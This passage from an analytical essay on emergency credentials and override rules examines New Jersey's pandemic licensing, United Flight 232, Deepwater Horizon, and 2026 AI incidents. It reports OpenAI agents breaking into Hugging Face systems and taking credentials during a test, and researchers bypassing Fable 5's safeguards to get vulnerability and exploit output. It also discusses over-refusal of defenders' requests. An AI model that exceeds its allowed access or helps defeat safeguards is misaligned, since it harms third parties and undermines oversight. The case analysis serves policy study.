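New Jersey's temporary emergency licensing programme had licensed more than 10,615 people by 14 April 2020, less than a month after it began, according to the New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *AG Grewal* (2020). By early January 2021, the total was 31,805. The agency then surveyed all of them, and *Impact Of The New Jersey COVID-19 Temporary Emergency Reciprocity Licensure Program* (Nguyen, Schaler-Haynes and colleagues, 2022) analysed the responses. Of the 10,449 people who replied, 7,552 had treated at least one patient in New Jersey and 2,897 had never used the licence.

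Among those who replied, 72 percent had used their licences, but active clinicians may have been more likely to answer. If nobody who failed to reply had used a licence, the true share was about 24 percent. Waiving a credential check does not help much if nobody has arranged work for the people it admits. People who had not used their licences most often said that they could not find new patients or a job, or that their existing patients had not needed them in New Jersey. A few had trouble joining a local organisation or did not know how to send bills.

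Among clinicians with the temporary licences, about three quarters of the nurses and respiratory therapists worked only inside New Jersey, and many of them treated hospital patients. More than 80 percent of the doctors and mental health providers worked only from outside the state, mostly by video or telephone. Rutgers Health's *Granting Temporary Health Care Licenses in Pandemic Expanded Health Access for Public* reported that this surprised the researchers, who had expected most licence holders to move to New Jersey and treat Covid-19.

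*Increasing Access to a Diverse Mental Health Workforce Through Emergency Reciprocity Licensure* (2022) estimates that more than 3,700 mental health providers used emergency reciprocity licences to treat about 30,100 patients, 40 percent of whom were new to them. Some of this care might not have happened without the licences, but 31 percent of the providers who used one treated only people who were already their patients. For those providers, the scheme mostly kept existing care going.

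Nguyen and colleagues also give a much larger total of 1.4 million people reached by all the clinicians. This figure is uncertain because it relies on clinicians' own estimates. Respiratory therapists reported an average of 410 patients a month, with a standard deviation of 2,860, so a few very large answers probably raised the average. Some respondents may have counted every patient in their hospital.

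Getting a licence within hours clearly saves applicants time. It is harder to show how much sooner patients got care, because the survey didn't ask how long they would otherwise have waited or how their treatment turned out. There was also no comparison group, and New Jersey relaxed its rules on telehealth and on other groups of health workers at about the same time. Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear way to measure the benefit without a database linking each temporary licence to the treatment its holder billed for.

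The survey is even weaker evidence about harm. Licence holders reported what they had done, and the published results include no complaints, disciplinary cases or patient outcomes, so they provide no estimate of e_x for the new arrivals. Some members of the research team also worked for the state agency that ran the scheme, which gave them access to the data but also an interest in a favourable result.

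Even a count of complaints could miss much of the harm. A patient who received bad advice by video might not know whether to complain in New Jersey or in the clinician's home state. Someone whose clinician had no insurance might see little point in suing. The scheme could also have hurt patients in other states by drawing nurses away from hospitals there. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility, and note that their results come from an early period when Covid-19 was concentrated in a few regions. Letting nurses move freely helps much less when every state is short of them.

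The temporary rules also lasted longer than planned. New Jersey first let licences for some professions expire on 30 June 2021 and set the rest to expire on 30 September, according to the New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *Notice to All Group 2 Individuals Holding Temporary Emergency Reciprocity Licenses*. It then extended the second group, and doctors, nurses and mental health providers kept their licences until 1 August 2022, according to the law firm Brach Eichler's *DCA Discontinues Temporary Emergency Reciprocity Licensure Program* (2022).

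Extending the licences may have been sensible, since the pandemic had not ended and patients had come to depend on their new clinicians. But each extension gave the state more time to run the checks it had skipped in the first week. An AI provider could give the analyst a four-hour emergency override after an identity check, and require the ordinary vetting before any renewal. It could also attach a unique number to everything she does under the override, so that if the dosing agent fails again a month later, the utility can find out whether her work contributed.

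## Four emergencies in which credentials or authority mattered

Access logs and patient registries rarely show how people reached a decision during an emergency, including whom they asked for permission and how long they waited. Accident investigators and the people involved sometimes record this. The four cases below concern an aircraft, an oil rig, a hacked company and a government order that withdrew two AI models. In each, a rule about who could act, or confusion about such a rule, affected events, and the timeline is detailed enough to ask what a different rule would have changed.

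### An off-duty instructor on United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago broke apart. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the official American investigation, explains that this led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems, which moved the flight controls. The controls had no manual backup. When the aircraft entered a turn that the first officer could not stop, the captain reduced power on the left engine and the wings levelled. For the rest of the flight, the crew steered mainly with the two remaining engines.

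| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:16 | The tail engine fails, and the hydraulic gauges read zero |
| 15:27 | The crew speaks to United's maintenance centre in San Francisco |
| 15:29:15 | A flight attendant tells the captain that a passenger has offered to help, and he invites the man up |
| 15:29:35 | The volunteer reaches the cockpit, and the captain soon sends him back to look at the wings |
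| By 15:32 | The volunteer has returned, and the captain has told him which throttle to move |
| 15:45 | The maintenance centre says that engineers are assembling |
| 16:00 | The aircraft touches down at Sioux City, Iowa, and breaks up |

The crash killed 111 of the 296 people on board, and another passenger died of his or her injuries a month later.

The volunteer was a DC-10 training check airman for United, a pilot who trains and tests other pilots. He held a DC-10 rating and a medical certificate, and had finished his training as a DC-10 captain less than three months earlier. He had flown DC-10s for 2,987 hours, but only 79 as captain. The flight engineer on duty had 33 hours in the DC-10.

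The volunteer therefore lacked only one of the four things a credential may attest, which was authority over this flight. The captain, whose emergency powers cover who may handle the controls, gave him that almost at once. The case is good support for flexible assignment, in which any qualified member of an organisation may step into a role that someone else holds that day. The equivalent at the waterworks would be a second engineer who has passed the course on the dosing agent and happens to be in the building on her day off. The case is much weaker support for admitting the chemist, because nobody asked the captain to trust a person who had never flown a DC-10.

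Even so, the volunteer's most useful skill may have been one that his credentials did not cover. They identified him as an experienced DC-10 pilot, but he also knew about a 1985 crash in Japan in which an airliner had lost its hydraulics, and he had practised for almost the same failure in a simulator.

The captain also limited what he handed over. He first asked the volunteer only to look at the wings and report back, then gave him the throttles but kept command. An organisation could design an emergency override the same way, letting a newcomer first diagnose the problem and then operate one control under supervision.

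If United had reserved the cockpit for the assigned crew, the volunteer could still have inspected the wings from the cabin, but one of the two pilots would have had to work the throttles as well. This might have been possible. The volunteer saw no movement in the main control surfaces, so a pilot could probably have let go of the controls with little effect, and the crew had kept the aircraft flying for 13 minutes before he arrived. But the throttles had to be adjusted constantly and unevenly with both hands, while the pilots also had to talk to controllers, find a runway and plan a landing without flaps. The volunteer probably improved everyone's chances, though nobody can say how many lives that saved.

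In this case, certified operators were present throughout, so D_c was zero and the earlier inequality gives no reason to admit anyone else. But the crew had more work than three people could easily do. A rule that admits outsiders only when the certified operator is absent would have kept the volunteer in his seat, so the rule should also cover an operator who is present but overwhelmed.

United's specialists on the ground contributed much less. The maintenance centre had no instructions that the crew did not already have, and its engineers were still gathering 15 minutes before the landing. They knew the aircraft well, but nobody had prepared instructions for this failure. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on remote help, such as the engineer guiding the chemist by video. Remote help works best when the expert already knows the answer and can be on the line within minutes.

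### Divided command on the Deepwater Horizon

The captain of Flight 232 could accept help without asking anyone. On the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig drilling the Macondo oil well off Louisiana, the man meant to command in an emergency did not know what he was allowed to do.

The rig had two leaders. A licensed ship's master commanded it while it moved between locations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe this arrangement as typical of offshore drilling rigs. An *offshore installation manager* was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the master was supposed to take over in an emergency even if the rig was still attached. The Coast Guard traced the split command to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands,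 where the owner had registered the rig. The error put it in a category that permitted two commanders.

At about 21:50 on 20 April 2010, drilling mud, oil and gas shot up from the well. The crew closed the blowout preventer, the equipment at the wellhead for sealing the well. But oil and gas already past it kept gushing onto the rig and ignited, according to the federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016). A second, more violent explosion then cut all electrical power.

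The rig had an emergency disconnect system, a stop function that should have sealed the well and released the rig from it. After the explosions, the master asked the installation manager for permission to use it, and the manager agreed. The subsea supervisor, who was on the bridge, had already tried the system. His control panel seemed to respond correctly, but he worked out that the signal had never left the panel. The master then gave the order to abandon the rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

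The Coast Guard found that the master already had the authority to disconnect and didn't know it. He apparently asked someone else as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reported that a visiting manager from Transocean, the rig's owner, testified that the master had turned to him and asked whether to order a disconnection. The manager recalled answering, "If you haven't disconnected by now, please do." He was outside the chain of command that included the crew members awaiting the order.

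A Wall Street Journal investigation that Fox News republished includes a smaller example. A 23-year-old who helped operate the navigation equipment noticed that nobody had sent a distress call, so she sent one herself. She recalled that the master rebuked her for doing so without his authority. This is one person's memory of a terrible night, but if it is accurate, the crew treated even a call for help as a restricted function, although a needless call would have done little harm compared with a missing one.

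#### Would an earlier disconnection have worked?

The trade magazine Professional Mariner interpreted the Coast Guard's findings to mean that unclear command may have delayed the disconnection. The Coast Guard itself concluded only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision. The master's question probably made no difference, because by the time he asked it the supervisor had already tried to disconnect and failed. Divided command could have mattered only if it had discouraged people from acting sooner.

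An attempt before the explosions would have had a better chance of getting a signal to the seabed, at least if the explosions broke the connection. Releasing the rig might have separated it from the fuel that fed the fire, even if the well had stayed open.

There are also reasons to doubt that trying to seal the well earlier would have helped much. Oil and gas were already above the blowout preventer, so sealing the well at that point would not have removed the fuel for the first explosion. The CSB also found that the explosion probably triggered an automatic system that should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well but failed to. The equipment on the seabed might also have failed if the master had ordered the well sealed a few minutes earlier. It is reasonable to conclude that an earlier attempt would have been worth making, but not that divided command caused the disaster.

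The rig's engines are a clearer example of a missed chance. When gas alarms went off on the bridge, nobody used the emergency shutdown to stop the engines, which could ignite the gas. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. The people on the bridge could have stopped the engines, but Transocean had given them no training or procedure on when to do so. They also had a reason to hesitate, because the rig used its engines to stay above the well, and a loss of power in 2008 had put its position at risk. Stopping the engines would therefore not have put the rig in an obviously safe state.

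Transocean's staff had weakened the automatic alternatives too. They routinely set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, so that people could sleep. The chief electrician had heard that one automatic shutdown system had been bypassed for five years. If a company turns off automation because of false alarms and relies on people to stop a system instead, it needs to be especially clear about who those people are.

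#### What a different rule would have changed

With a single commander, the master would not have needed to ask anyone. This would have saved some time, though the investigators do not estimate how much. The Coast Guard recommended something similar when it called for rules that clearly designate the person in charge in both normal operation and emergencies.

A rule that let anyone on the bridge disconnect the rig would have changed little after the explosions, since the subsea supervisor acted without waiting for the master. The rule might have helped earlier if somebody had recognised the danger and felt free to act, but it would not have made the danger easier to recognise. The drilling crew knew the most about the state of the well, but they were on the drill floor, where the explosions killed many of them.

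The rig, unlike the waterworks at night, had its certified people on board, and none of them was waiting for a credential. The master was already allowed to act and only needed to know it. An AI company could have the same problem if its on-call engineer is allowed to end a training run but believes she needs a director's approval. Fixing this would be easier than admitting outside experts, because the company only has to name the person, tell her, and rehearse the decision with her. Transocean's crew held fire drills at the same time every week but never practised for a blowout that forced them to abandon the rig.

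### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their abilities. Hugging Face's security team could remove the intruder, close the route it had used and replace stolen credentials without asking anybody. But the team needed outside help to work out what the agents had done, because the agents had taken far too many actions for people to review quickly.

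According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team next tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models hosted by other companies. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Chinese company Z.ai had released it a month earlier.

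GLM-5.2 helped the team reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said the work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the team could analyze the logs without sending the stolen passwords in them outside the company.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that containment and forensic work were under way when the two teams made contact. It then brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, as The Record also reported.

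The security team had the skill to investigate and the authority to do so on its own systems, but it did not have the providers' approval. OpenAI gave its approval only after the team had found another way. People therefore often treat the case as an argument for changing the rules, and they have drawn at least four different lessons from it.

#### An emergency route

A provider could have offered an emergency override that let the team submit its logs at once. Hugging Face is a well-known company, so someone at the provider could have phoned its head of security to confirm the request. At the time, the alternative was a formal application, and even the two-day review that Anthropic was aiming for by December would have taken longer than the whole analysis.

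A company that has just suffered a break-in cannot easily prove its identity. The intruder had stolen Hugging Face credentials, so a provider could not have trusted an urgent message just because it came from a Hugging Face account. The provider would have needed a contact that both sides had agreed on beforehand, which is a small form of pre-authorisation.

Hugging Face also did not know who had attacked it. If it had used an emergency route at OpenAI, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had caused the break-in. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have misused the logs, but a victim who does not know the attacker has good reason to be careful about who receives the evidence.

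#### Approval in advance

Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if it had been approved before the attack. Getting approval would have taken little effort, since OpenAI's programme already existed and Hugging Face clearly met its standards.

But the logs, including the stolen credentials, would still have gone to an outside company. Approved users can also have requests refused, and they can lose access altogether, as happened to some of Anthropic's vetted customers the month before.

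#### A model in reserve

Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells responders to account for model refusals when planning their forensic tools. Forrester, a research firm, pointed out that Hugging Face's team had to make a high-stakes decision about trusting a new model during the incident.

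This is the only one of the arrangements that anyone tried in this case, and it worked. Its success depended partly on luck and resources. If the attack had come in May, GLM-5.2 would not have existed and the team would have had to use an older model. Hugging Face also specialises in hosting such models, so it had the machines and the people to run one at short notice, whereas the waterworks has neither.

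Hugging Face has a commercial reason to favour this lesson, because its business is built around open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, who has opposed policies that would restrict open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that they let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". The company is more measured in its own disclosure, which states that the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

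#### Fewer refusals for everyone

Forlini quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, as arguing more broadly that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

This argument is fairly strong for reading attack logs. If anyone can download a model that does the job, a hosted model's refusal barely hinders an attacker, but it considerably hinders a defender who lacks the machines to run one. In the earlier inequality, M is low for this task, and the provider might do better to stop refusing it than to build an override. The argument is weaker for tasks at which the best hosted models are still ahead, such as building a new and complicated attack. It also fails if the filter can't tell the two kinds of request apart, since the provider would then have to loosen both.

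#### Weighing the lessons

The case supports preparation more than an emergency override. Hugging Face could have applied for approval or tested an open model before the attack, and either would probably have been faster and safer than persuading a stranger at a provider during it. An override would mainly help organisations that had not prepared, which are also the hardest to verify. A small utility could prepare through an approved security firm, ideally one that also runs its own model.

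It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. SANS, a security training institute, argued that they deserve more attention than the break-in. Hugging Face reported that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but did not say how much time it lost before switching models. The refusals affected the diagnosis but did not stop the team from removing the intruder. If the team lost one afternoon, the case is a warning about what could happen to a less capable victim rather than an example of serious damage.

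### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Hugging Face's staff did not have approval and had never asked for it. A month earlier, Anthropic's customers had lost access the company had already given them.

Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

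The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access to the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered Anthropic to shut them down for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

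Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, two weeks after the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (see also Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The public had been without it for almost 19 days. Many of Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because the company was still negotiating their access with the government.

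#### Why the government acted

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied with the order but thought it unjustified. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, though it reported that Commerce Department researchers also considered its safeguards extremely strong.

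The government's position is easier to defend as a decision under uncertainty. On 12 June, officials could not be sure whether the researchers had found a minor gap or the first sign of a serious one. If an attacker had used the gap to obtain a dangerous capability, nobody could have taken that capability back, whereas a suspension is reversible. The same reasoning supports stopping the dosing agent before anyone knows what is wrong with it. But stopping a system does little harm only if few people depend on it. The government's letter did not specify its concern, although officials told Anthropic verbally about a possible bypass. The two sides later reviewed the evidence together.

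#### What security teams lost

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that companies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test new defences. Anthropic had opened the model to more than 150 further organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the publication that defenders had limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the suspension shortened it. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders.

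The loss was therefore mostly two weeks or more of searching and repair. None of the people who complained cited an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos. Teams could still use older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The public lost little security work when Fable 5 disappeared, because its filters had blocked most security requests.

An organisation in the middle of an attack could have lost much more. If the water utility had arranged Mythos access for its analyst and attackers had struck that Friday night, her approval would have been useless, and she would have had a few hours at most to find a substitute. Pre-authorisation protects a user from delays in the provider's checks, but not from a government that withdraws the model. A utility that relies on a provider therefore needs a tested alternative, even if it is less capable.

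Fable 5 was also somewhat stricter when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When Hugging Face submitted its logs about two weeks later, Fable was one of the models that refused. It is unclear whether the new filter caused the refusal, since the old one might well have blocked the same material.

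#### Could a narrower measure have worked?

If Anthropic had been able to verify each user's nationality on 12 June, it could have obeyed the order and left American users connected. Verification was most realistic for Mythos 5, which had few users, all at organisations Anthropic already knew. It would have been much harder for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them would have had to show a passport before using the model for routine tasks.

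Even perfect verification would have left many security teams unable to work properly. Gloster noted that technology companies rely on foreign engineers and researchers, and that a blunt restriction can split teams, slow repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds. An American analyst might have kept access while a foreign colleague who understood the affected software lost it. The order would also have barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the model whose safeguards they may have been trying to repair. These employees were certified operators in every sense used so far, because their employer had examined them and given them the job.

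Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. The report concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards that an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. The vetted users of Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the technique offered them almost nothing new. The government could have left their access in place and asked Anthropic to tighten Fable 5's safeguards. The eventual outcome was roughly the same, as Mythos 5 returned first to selected organisations and Fable 5 followed once it had a new filter.

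A narrower measure was therefore probably possible, but it required more than verification. The government also needed to restrict something closer to the actual risk, such as a particular capability or a group of unvetted users, and Anthropic needed a way to switch off that capability alone within minutes. Anthropic already had part of this mechanism, because Fable 5 could pass blocked requests to an older model. A temporary rule that sent every cybersecurity request to the older model might have contained the problem while letting everyone else continue. However, officials would have had to trust the filter to recognise those requests, and the researchers had just bypassed it.

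An AI provider should decide in advance which facts about users it may suddenly need. Collecting everyone's nationality would be intrusive and would create a valuable target for thieves. Recording the organisation, country and purpose of each user with relaxed safeguards would be less burdensome, and would let the provider keep at least some defenders connected when a government or a new vulnerability forces it to act.

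### Refusals that nobody reports

These cases are well documented because something went wrong in public. When a restriction works, there is usually nothing to investigate. If a captain sends an overconfident passenger back to his seat and then lands safely, no safety board report will discuss the passenger.

Suppose AI providers refuse 1,000 people a year who claim to be in an emergency, and 980 of them are lying. If two of the 20 genuine victims later complain in public, journalists have two stories about harmful refusals. The liars have no reason to tell anyone, so nobody writes about the attacks that the providers prevented. Someone who read both stories could easily conclude that the refusals did only harm, although 98 percent of them were correct.

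The same filters that blocked Hugging Face may have stopped several attackers that weekend. We also can't observe what foreign users would have done with Fable 5 during the 19 days they couldn't use it. Divided command was typical of drilling rigs, so many crews must have worked under it for years without a disaster. That doesn't make it safe, but we can't tell from one blowout how much danger it added.

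Some successful exceptions also go unreported. If a night-shift worker lets a skilled colleague use her account and the colleague fixes the fault in ten minutes, both may keep quiet because sharing the account broke the rules. Case reports therefore miss evidence for both sides, and there is no reason to expect the omissions to cancel out.

Hindsight adds another distortion, because investigators know which alarm was real and the right decision looks more obvious to them than it did to the people on the bridge. Investigators also depend on what witnesses remember and what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published the first detailed account of an event that could damage their own reputation.

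A provider could recover some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. It could record everyone it refuses during a claimed emergency and contact a random sample of them a month later through an independently verified channel. It could then publish how many were genuine and what harm the refusal caused them. Impostors would rarely answer, but failing to answer wouldn't prove fraud, so the provider would have to count non-responses separately.
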